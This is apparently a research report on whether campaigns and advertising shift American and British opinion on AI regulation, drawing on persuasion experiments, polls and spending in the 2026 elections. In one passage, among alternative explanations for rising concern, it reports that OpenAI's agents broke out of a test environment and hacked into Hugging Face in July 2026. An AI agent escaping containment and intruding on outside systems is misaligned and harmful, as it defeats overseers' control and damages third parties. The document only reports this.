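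At the highest volume, the advertising cost about $3 million a week. J-PAL calculates that persuading 5% of an electorate of 14 million at that price costs less than $5 per person persuaded, but this is good value only if people vote that week.

The main advertisement showed landscapes and ordinary Texans while Perry talked about his pride in the state. It gave viewers few reasons to remember, so an advertisement that argued for an AI licensing agency might have a longer-lasting effect. However, *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) compared records of where advertisements ran with surveys of voters and found that effects faded quickly across many campaigns. In the 2000 presidential race, half of the effect disappeared in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the effects started larger but halved within one or two days, and nothing measurable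 remained in the long term.

Campaigns chose where to run those advertisements, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Texas experiment. However, a small part of the effect of the presidential advertisements lasted at least six weeks. Hill and colleagues explain that most people answer from whatever they can recall at the time, so a message stops affecting their answers once they forget it. Others, they say, update their judgement as they listen and keep it after forgetting the message.

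Suppose an advertisement raises support for a licensing agency by 4 points and the effect halves every week. The effect is 2 points after one week, 1 after two, 0.5 after three and 0.25 after four. In general:

effect remaining = initial effect × (1/2)^(days passed / days it takes to halve)

The table compares this with the faster decay in the 2000 race and with a case where a quarter of the effect is permanent.

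| How the 4 points fade | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half disappears every four days | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Half disappears every week | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 points halve every week and 1 point lasts | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1 |

An experiment would need roughly 300,000 people in each group to distinguish an effect of 0.25 points from chance. The bottom row also shows why a campaign might do better with a message that gains 2 lasting points than with one that gains 4 and loses most of them, although the second would look better in a survey taken on the day people saw the message.

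Repeating a message can sustain its effect. Hill and colleagues make this argument about wartime propaganda and the long conflict between the parties, where the messages never stop. If a new advertisement adds 4 points every week and half the total fades before the next one, support eventually moves between 8 points above its starting level just after each advertisement and 4 points above it just before the next. This calculation optimistically assumes that the tenth advertisement works as well as the first. Repetition would also be expensive, at about $36 million for 12 weeks at the highest Texas volume.

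*Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* reports a later experiment, in the 2014 race for the same office, in which some effects on voters' views of the sponsoring candidate did last when the campaign combined several kinds of contact. Television was the most effective kind.

### Conversations that lasted three months

The best-known evidence of lasting persuasion comes from Miami, where the county commission had passed a law in December 2014 protecting transgender people from discrimination. Two advocacy groups feared a backlash, so they sent canvassers to voters' homes. To test whether the visits worked, Broockman and Kalla (2016) randomly assigned the households of 1,825 voters to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Across both groups, 501 people came to the door.

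The conversations lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers said that voters might have to decide whether to keep the law, asked people to explain their views and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences.

People's warmth towards transgender people rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. After three months, acceptance was still higher than in the recycling group.

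The evidence on the law itself is less clear. Surveys after three days and three weeks found no difference in support. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question. In the six-week survey, people who had the conversation supported the law by 0.36 points more on a seven-point scale, and after three months the difference was 0.30. Broockman and Kalla registered their suspicion before the six-week survey, which makes the change of wording less worrying. But the three-month result is statistically significant only on the one-sided test they used, and it would narrowly miss significance on a standard two-sided test.

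This experiment also replaced the evidence from LaCour and Green's earlier study of the same organisation's canvassing, which *Science* published and later retracted.

Several differences might explain why these effects lasted and Perry's did not.

- Voters in Miami had to explain and reconsider their own views, while viewers in Texas could half-watch an advertisement between programmes.
- The conversations dealt with feelings about a group of people. Perry's advertisements dealt with a choice of candidate, in a campaign that gave voters new information every week.
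- The Miami study counted only people who opened the door. The Texas polls covered whole media markets, including people who never saw the advertisements.

No experiment varied these one at a time, and Broockman and Kalla say they can't be certain that imagining someone else's perspective caused the change. Talking to people at home isn't enough by itself, because Working America's visits late in the 2016 race had no detectable effect, even initially.

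Persuasion can also last without a conversation. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that five opinion articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month. Part of the effect of the British chatbot conversations also lasted a month. Reading an article or answering a chatbot takes more effort than watching Perry's advertisement, so these results fit the idea that people keep opinions they have had to think about.

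That is encouraging for campaigners with a reasoned case for incident reporting, but such conversations are hard to hold on a large scale. Speaking to 100,000 voters for ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, not counting the time spent walking between houses.

### What happens when people hear both sides

Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competition between messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). One of their experiments concerned a proposal to limit a city's growth. They first asked a separate group to rate how strong the arguments seemed. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the limits, and higher housing costs were a strong argument against them. The weaker arguments concerned community life and whether voters were competent to decide such a complicated matter.

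A strong argument heard alone moved opinion toward its side. When people heard strong arguments from both sides together, the effects largely cancelled out. A strong argument usually beat a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more often. Weak arguments sometimes backfired when people heard them with a strong opposing argument.

If this account is right, an AI company can't defeat a strong argument for testing just by repeating a weak reply, but a strong reply could erase the campaign's gains. "Strong" here means only that people found the argument persuasive, so a false claim about the cost of testing can be stronger than an accurate one about laboratory procedures.

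In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman gave people competing messages days or weeks apart, on topics including the Patriot Act (the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks). Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the earlier one had faded, but those who had thought carefully about the first message tended to keep the opinion it had given them. Hill and colleagues describe a similar result from Chong and Druckman's 2011 study on urban growth, in which strong arguments mostly lost their effect within 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoyed thinking hard.

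Timing matters because the effects of advertising fade. Suppose supporters of a testing law raise support by 4 points four weeks before a vote, and opponents lower it by 4 points one week before. If both effects halve weekly, 0.25 points of the gain and 2 points of the loss remain at the vote, leaving support 1.75 points lower than if nobody had campaigned. If both sides had advertised on the same day, the effects would have cancelled out. Supporters who can afford only one burst of advertising would therefore do better to run it just before the vote, if they know when that will be.

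In Miami, the conversations still had an effect after people saw opposing advertising. During the six-week survey, Broockman and Kalla showed every participant one of three real advertisements that used hostile stereotypes of transgender people. Support for the law fell in both groups, but people who had had the conversation still supported it by 0.40 points more than the others. By the three-month survey, the advertisement's effect had faded. The canvassers had already shown voters arguments on both sides, which may have prepared them for the advertisement, although the study didn't test this. One advertisement is also mild compared with a full opposing campaign. In November 2015, Houston voters rejected a similar law after a campaign in which opponents portrayed transgender women as a danger to girls in public toilets.

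### Food labels in California

Public support for a rule can shrink during a full campaign, as it did for California's Proposition 37 in 2012. The measure would have required labels on many foods made from genetically modified plants or animals and stopped companies from marketing such foods as "natural". Supporters argued that people had a right to know what they were eating. Like a requirement to test AI before release, the rule sounded modest and would have applied mainly to companies.

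In September, a poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favour of the measure and 25% against. Opponents began advertising heavily on television around the start of October. Later that month, the same pollsters found 44% in favour and 42% against. The measure lost on 6 November, with 48.6% voting yes and 51.4% voting no.

Opponents spent about $46 million and supporters about $9 million. The seed company Monsanto alone gave more than $8 million, and other pesticide and food companies paid for most of the rest. Their campaign rarely defended genetic modification itself. It concentrated on the details of the rule:

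- Labelling would raise an average family's grocery bill by hundreds of dollars a year, according to a study the opponents had paid for. Supporters replied that printing a different label costs almost nothing, but the study assumed that companies would switch to more expensive ingredients to avoid the label.
- The exemptions made little sense. Soy milk might need a label, while milk from cows fed on modified grain would not, and restaurant meals were exempt.
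- Private citizens could sue over missing labels, which opponents said would enrich lawyers at the expense of farmers and shops.

The fall in support was too large to have come from undecided voters alone. About 14% had no opinion in September. If all of them had voted no, the opposition would have reached only 39%, so at least another 12 points must have come from people who had said yes. This assumes that the September sample resembled the people who voted, which may not be quite true.

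The case suggests that a large early majority may depend on people not having thought about the drawbacks. A poll question about labelling tells people the benefit, and opponents later tell them the drawbacks. Support for AI testing could fall in the same way if companies argued that it would delay new medicines, exempt foreign developers and produce endless lawsuits. Industry-funded political groups would have the money to make that case.

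But nobody assigned the advertising at random, and other explanations are plausible. Ballot measures often lose support as the vote approaches, partly because unsure voters tend to vote no. Major newspapers, including the Los Angeles Times, advised readers to reject the measure, and some voters may have followed that advice without seeing an advertisement. The exemptions were also a weakness in the drafting, and a simpler measure might have kept more support. Finally, because the campaign was one-sided, we can't tell whether the quality of the opponents' arguments or the amount they spent mattered more.

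Polling error may also account for some of the drop. An online poll for Pepperdine University and the California Business Roundtable put support at about 67% in late September and 39% by the end of October. The October figure was nearly 10 points below the actual result.

The same pattern appeared in Washington State a year later, so a fault in California's drafting is less convincing as the whole explanation. An Elway poll in September 2013 found 66% in favour of labelling and 21% against. By October, support had fallen to 46% and opposition had risen to 42%. Opponents again spent far more than supporters, and the measure lost narrowly.

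The vote on Proposition 37 was still close, though its supporters had only a fifth of their opponents' money. The measure lost about a fifth of its September support. If AI rules lost the same proportion, support for safety standards would fall from 86% in the Quinnipiac poll to about 69%, and support for a pause would fall from 48% in the Politico poll to about 38%. The actual losses could be very different, but a rule that starts with overwhelming support can lose many supporters and still keep a majority.

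### Opposing messages about AI

Few researchers have tested how opposing arguments affect support for AI rules. The closest test is an experiment with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). Some participants read that AI could cut energy use and carbon emissions in buildings, others read that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country, and a control group read nothing. Each text cited either a scientist or a news article.

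Everyone then rated whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 42. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points. The positive text lowered it by 4.2, but chance could explain that drop. Only the version of the positive text that cited a news article had a clear effect, lowering support by 6.0 points. The abstract's claim that positive messages lowered support for regulation is therefore a little too confident.

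The texts changed beliefs about AI's environmental effects far more than they changed views on regulation. The positive text made people 20.5 points more optimistic about those effects, about five times the size of its effect on support for rules. A company could probably convince people that AI is green and still face most of the same demand for regulation.

The positive text changed support for stricter rules for AI companies much less than it changed support for a policy companies wanted. It raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. The text was about energy in buildings, so it was directly relevant to the subsidies but not to the rules. An argument against the rules themselves, as in California, might have reduced support for them more.

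Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) tested five pro-AI arguments in Britain. Teneo advises companies on communications, so it has an interest in finding messages that work for them. It randomly assigned 2,004 adults to one of the arguments, each about 150 words long, or to a control group. The table shows how many then supported the increasing use of AI.

| Message | Support |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% |
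| AI will improve public services | 56% |
| AI will make everyday life easier | 52% |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% |
| AI will make people better off | 46% |
| AI can be safe, with clear rules and strong safeguards | 45% |

With about 330 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 8 points, so only the public-services message clearly worked. The most common reason people gave for liking it was shorter waiting times in the National Health Service, which 27% mentioned. Most of those who saw the safeguards message found it believable and relevant, but they were no more likely than the control group to support more use of AI.

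Teneo didn't ask about rules in its survey, and someone who wants AI to shorten hospital queues can also want a regulator to test it first. The result still suggests how an effective opposing campaign might work. Companies could say that a testing law would keep useful tools out of hospitals, though Teneo didn't test that claim.

Diffusion.Au's British study, *What the UK public thinks about AI*, compared people's reactions during a message with a rating they gave afterwards. Participants heard five messages in random order and, as each one played, moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found it. One message promised innovation and growth with clear, risk-based rules. The others argued for an independent regulator, copyright protection, a voice for workers, and safeguards against long-term risks.

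The innovation message started highest, averaging 62.5 after ten seconds. Its average fell only slightly, from 68.7 at the end of the recording to 67.1 in the later rating, although the researchers write that its support collapsed on reflection. Most people still found the message persuasive, but it became more divisive. Its average fell from 64 to 61 among the group the researchers call Alarmed Populists and from 64 to 60 among the Uncertain Middle, while it rose from 65 to 75 among Market Optimists.

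By contrast, most groups came to rate the message about long-term risk much higher than they did at first. It started at 53.9, the lowest of the five, and briefly dropped below the neutral 50 after the recording ended, but later reached 77 among Alarmed Populists. Tests that record first reactions, such as the Seismic Foundation's quick choices between messages, could therefore underrate warnings about catastrophe.

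These comparisons have two weaknesses. The later rating came in the same survey and used a different kind of question, so some of the change may come from the question format. People can also rate a message as persuasive without supporting its policy. Because the messages came in random order, some people heard the innovation message first and others heard it after several arguments for stronger protections. Comparing the two groups' ratings would show whether hearing competing arguments first made the innovation message less persuasive.

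The table shows which studies checked for lasting effects and which exposed people to opposing messages.

| Study | Subject | Opposing messages | Delayed follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Candidate for governor | None added by researchers | Yes, about five weeks |
| Broockman and Kalla | Anti-discrimination law | Yes | Yes, up to three months |
| Coppock and colleagues | Several policies | No | Yes, at least a month |
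| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental rules for AI companies | Each person saw one side | No |
| Teneo | More use of AI | Each person saw one side | No |
| *What the UK public thinks about AI* | Five AI policy messages | Yes | No, only a later rating in the same survey |

Margalit and Raviv's study of AI in government is a partial exception to the lack of follow-ups on AI. The effect of expert commentary remained days later, but a campaign may need its effect to last for months until a vote.

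### The argument about China

Opponents of AI rules often argue that a slowdown would let China take the lead. The effect of this argument may be hard to predict, as a randomised question in the British study shows. A third of the sample rated how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI. Another third were asked the same question with the words "before China does" added, and the rest were asked a version that contrasted British AI with reliance on American technology.

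Mentioning China raised the share who called the goal extremely or very important from 53% to 55%, while mentioning the United States raised it to 63%. Although the overall change for China was small, answers at both ends of the scale became more common. "Extremely important" rose from 25% to 32%, and "not very important at all" rose from 7% to 10%. The share who called the goal important rose by 20 points among people who had voted for the right-wing party Reform UK in 2024 and fell by 8 among Green voters, although these groups were small enough that chance could have affected the results.

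People can want Britain to build its own AI and still support rules for it. The group that reacted most strongly to the mention of China, called Hopeful Regulators, also favoured strong regulation. Some people may hear "before China does" as a reason to remove restrictions, and others as a reason to build AI under British safeguards. To test this directly, researchers could describe a law requiring AI testing, tell a random half of participants that Chinese companies would not have to follow it, and ask everyone for their view of the law then and again a month later.

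## Whether AI campaigns have changed American and British opinion since 2023

Since 2023, campaigners have argued about AI rules through open letters, television advertisements, street protests and election spending. Americans became more worried about AI over the same period, by some measures. But pollsters rarely repeated questions about specific rules, and a national poll can't separate the effect of a campaign from the effects of other events.

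### The main campaigns

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the letter, the statement did not propose a specific policy, so someone it convinced might have become more worried about AI without taking a position on testing, licensing or a pause.

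In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Combs's *Protect what's human* lists Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice among the signatories.

The institute launched an $8 million American advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in February 2026. In one 60-second advertisement, a narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines can't raise children. Another praises the hands that built America and ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Neither advertisement names a specific measure, so they are better suited to raising general worry than to winning support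 for a particular law.

At the highest spending rate in the Texas experiment with Rick Perry's advertisements, $8 million would cover about 37 million people for one week, or one American adult in seven. If the effect on them were 4.7 points, as it was for Perry, national opinion would move by about 0.7 points, and the change would probably be gone a week later. Advertising has also become more expensive since 2006.

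In Britain, about a hundred parliamentarians support ControlAI's calls, and PauseAI helped organise a 300-person march. Both could influence a bill without changing the results of a national poll.

The largest sums went into the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants a single set of light national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, a network with the same name as the London polling firm. Public First supports candidates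 who want stricter rules, and Anthropic is one of its main backers. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes industry-backed candidates.

### Why different questions don't make a trend

Polls from different dates show a trend only if they use the same wording, because wording can affect answers more than years of campaigning can. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, so opinion doesn't seem to have changed.

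But Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, which leaves almost no one without an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the "too fast" share was 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. The polls then seem to show a 10-point fall, but neither comparison is reliable.

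In early May 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents agreed, so the national figure must have been below 71%. It would be a mistake to credit a campaign with this drop.

### Trends in worry

In its longest-running question, Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025) reports that the "more concerned" share had risen 13 points since 2021, to 50%, while the "more excited" share had fallen from 18% to 10%.

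In Pew's polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so two more years of campaigning produced no visible increase. Both open letters of 2023 appeared during the earlier rise and may have contributed to it. ChatGPT is at least as plausible an explanation, since OpenAI had released it only about two weeks before the December 2022 poll and most people first heard of it in the following months.

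In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. The increase was 13 points among both liberals and voters under 30.

By contrast, Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. But Gallup asked people to weigh AI's benefits against its harms, so someone could become more worried and still answer that the two are about equal.

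The table includes only questions that pollsters repeated.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 50% (2025) |
| Fox News: extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (2023) | 63% (2025) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% (2024) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI could end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
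| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Existential Risk Observatory: name AI as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (2022) | 34% (2026) |

The last row measures awareness, and a person can name AI as a possible cause of extinction without being worried about it. That row is still the best sign that the extinction argument has reached more people.

Persuasion alone does not easily explain the YouGov figures. Coppock's experiments suggest that people on both sides usually move in the same direction when they hear the same argument, but conservatives in the YouGov polls did not move at all. Campaigns may have reached mostly liberals, or liberals may have reacted to something else, such as Trump's support for AI companies.

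### Trends in policy positions and salience

No national survey series appears to track support for licensing, strict liability or a pause with the same wording from 2023 to 2026. The closest is the 2022 and 2023 survey of American local officials, but it covered regulation in general and did not sample the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeated a question about whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, but both of its surveys took place in 2026, so they can't show what earlier campaigns achieved.

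Three polls show falling percentages, but they asked different questions, so they are not good evidence that public support for caution has collapsed. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development in August 2023. In October 2025, a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved AI safe. In the Politico poll of September 2026, only 48% chose a pause. Slowing down is a milder demand than stopping, and a pause that ends once AI is safe is easier to support than one justified by AI already being "good enough". The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the first poll, and the Future of Life Institute also both want stricter rules.

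In April 2025, 47% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 45% said so when the question was repeated in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). People could learn about testing rules without feeling more knowledgeable about AI in general, but these results give no sign that campaigns had made the subject much more familiar.

Salience is also hard to track over time, although AI has ranked low whenever pollsters compared it with many other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September 2026 survey of 1,502 registered voters. The survey was sponsored by a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI regulation. The result is more believable because the organisation had reason to want a higher ranking.

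There is less British evidence. Surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the share of people who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022–23 to 72% in 2024–25. But the question didn't name a specific law, and the second survey came before the campaigns of late 2025 and 2026. The larger British polls described earlier, such as the one by King's College London, each measured opinion only once.

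### Whether fear of losing control has fallen

According to one account of public opinion, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%. But Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern was holding steady at around 60% in various polls.

The 67% matches the share of people in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll who believed AI would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. If the figure came from that poll, it measures what people expected, and the consequences could include lost jobs or fake videos as well as a system that escapes its developers. A 36% figure from a narrower question, or from counting only "very concerned" answers, would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

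Other polls also make a fall of 31 points unlikely. In September 2026, CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. None of the repeated questions in the table shows a similar drop. The figure of about 60% is therefore better supported, but only as a rough level, because Trippenbach and colleagues combined different polls. It doesn't rule out a smaller rise or fall, and their paper appeared before the events of 2026.

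### Other reasons opinion may have changed

Even a perfectly measured trend can't rule out causes other than campaigns, and there were several. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its latest model over safety concerns. AP-NORC conducted its poll later that month. With no earlier result for the same question, the 64% can't show whether opinion changed after these events, let alone why.

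People had other reasons to worry about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% feared that AI would put too many people permanently out of work. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the previous year as companies built more data centres, an increase that extinction warnings are unlikely to explain.

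Events can't always be separated from campaigns. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer, was news in its own right, and she later endorsed the Protect What's Human advertisements. The 2023 pause letter reached most people through news reports. If the letter caused some of the coverage, removing the effect of the news from a trend in opinion would also remove part of the letter's effect.

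A flat trend doesn't prove that campaigns failed, either. Rutgers University found that the share of American adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a serious threat. If wider use lowered worry by 3 points while campaigns raised it by 3, polls would show no change.

### Why national polls would miss most campaigns

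A campaign that works on everyone it reaches may still be invisible in a national poll:

national effect = effect on people reached × share of adults reached

If an advertisement raises support for a testing law by 2 points among the 20% of adults who see it, national support rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points. Suppose pollsters measure support before and after, each time with a margin of error of 2.2 points, as in the Politico poll. Both polls can be wrong, so the margin for the difference between them is larger:

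margin of the difference = √(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.1 points

The campaign's effect is about an eighth of that. Support could easily seem to fall by 2 points after a campaign that raised it.

The table shows how many people each poll would need for the effect to equal the margin of error on the difference between polls. It assumes simple random samples and support near 50%. Even at these sizes, the polls would miss a real effect about half the time.

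| Adults reached | Effect on them | National effect | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 0.4 points | about 120,000 |
| 20% | 5 points | 1 point | about 19,000 |
| 50% | 5 points | 2.5 points | about 3,100 |
| 80% | 5 points | 4 points | about 1,200 |

Real polls are somewhat less precise, because pollsters have to weight their samples to match the population. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults in September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, so two such polls could differ by about 4.1 points by chance. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, with a margin of 1.8 points, so two such surveys could detect a change of about 2.5 points. The 7-point rise in the Fox News polls is large enough to be real, but few campaigns could produce an effect of that size alone.

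A randomised test would avoid both problems, but no AI campaign described here appears to have published one of its own advertising. The studies by the Seismic Foundation, Social Change Lab and the Existential Risk Observatory tested other material. The Future of Life Institute could have shown its advertisements in a random selection of cities first, as Perry's campaign did in Texas. Without such a test, the effect of the $8 million on support for any AI rule is unknown.

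### What the election spending achieved

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but mostly in races that offered little evidence about public opinion. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They were incomplete because two of the races Leading the Future entered had no declared winner when the article was published.

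| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

A tracker cited by Stan counted a lower total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals may include state races and other costs.

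Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't mean that its message was more popular, because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

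The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, who had co-written the state's law on frontier AI. He lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

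Leading the Future's most expensive campaign in a competitive general election also failed. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* adds that two Republican House candidates whom the network backed with more than $500,000 each also lost.

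A national swing to the Democrats explains these candidates' losses more simply than a backlash against the industry's money does, because most of the Republicans whom Public First supported in close races also lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for links to companies that oppose regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

Campaign spending didn't always secure a candidate's agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Still, the network may not need to win over the public. A federal bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, so opponents of new rules only have to stop it at one stage.

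### AI as a voting issue

Data centres were a major issue in the elections, but how much they appear to have influenced voters depends on what pollsters asked. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But in the *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

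These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues a major factor but can pick only one as the most important. The NBC question also named data centres, which may have reminded some voters of an issue they would not otherwise have mentioned. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important one.

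The ballot measures are stronger evidence because people voted on specific proposals. Voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 cases, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine, according to The Conversation.

Safety campaigners can't take much credit for this opposition to data centres. In an August survey reported in The Conversation, 28% of opponents cited the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or AI companies. Someone who votes against a data centre because it is noisy may have no opinion on whether developers should test their models for dangerous abilities.

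The pressure did change what politicians said. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", but later announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said the halt existed in name only. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats also ended long periods of Republican control in Ohio and Georgia with platforms that were tough on data centres. Abbott's reversal fits Zaller's later idea that leaders often follow voters.

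### Whether AI money caused a backlash

Claims that AI money repels voters rest mainly on a poll that advocates paid for. Guardrails Action, which supports strict AI regulation, and the polling organisation Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams (2026) reports that roughly three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate with funding from AI super PACs. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) uses the same survey to argue that the spending is backfiring, and adds that a quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres.

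A sponsor's interest doesn't make a poll wrong, but these questions were hypothetical. Respondents learned about the money from the questions, while many real voters never learn who paid for an advertisement. It is also easy to promise in a survey to switch parties. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

The evidence that data centres helped Democrats is better but also incomplete. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes an exit poll, publicised by the advocacy group Climate Power, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. The Conversation's researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have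 won votes, or people who already preferred Democratic candidates may have adopted those candidates' position.

Any advantage Democrats gained from data centres did not clearly extend to AI as a whole. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party.
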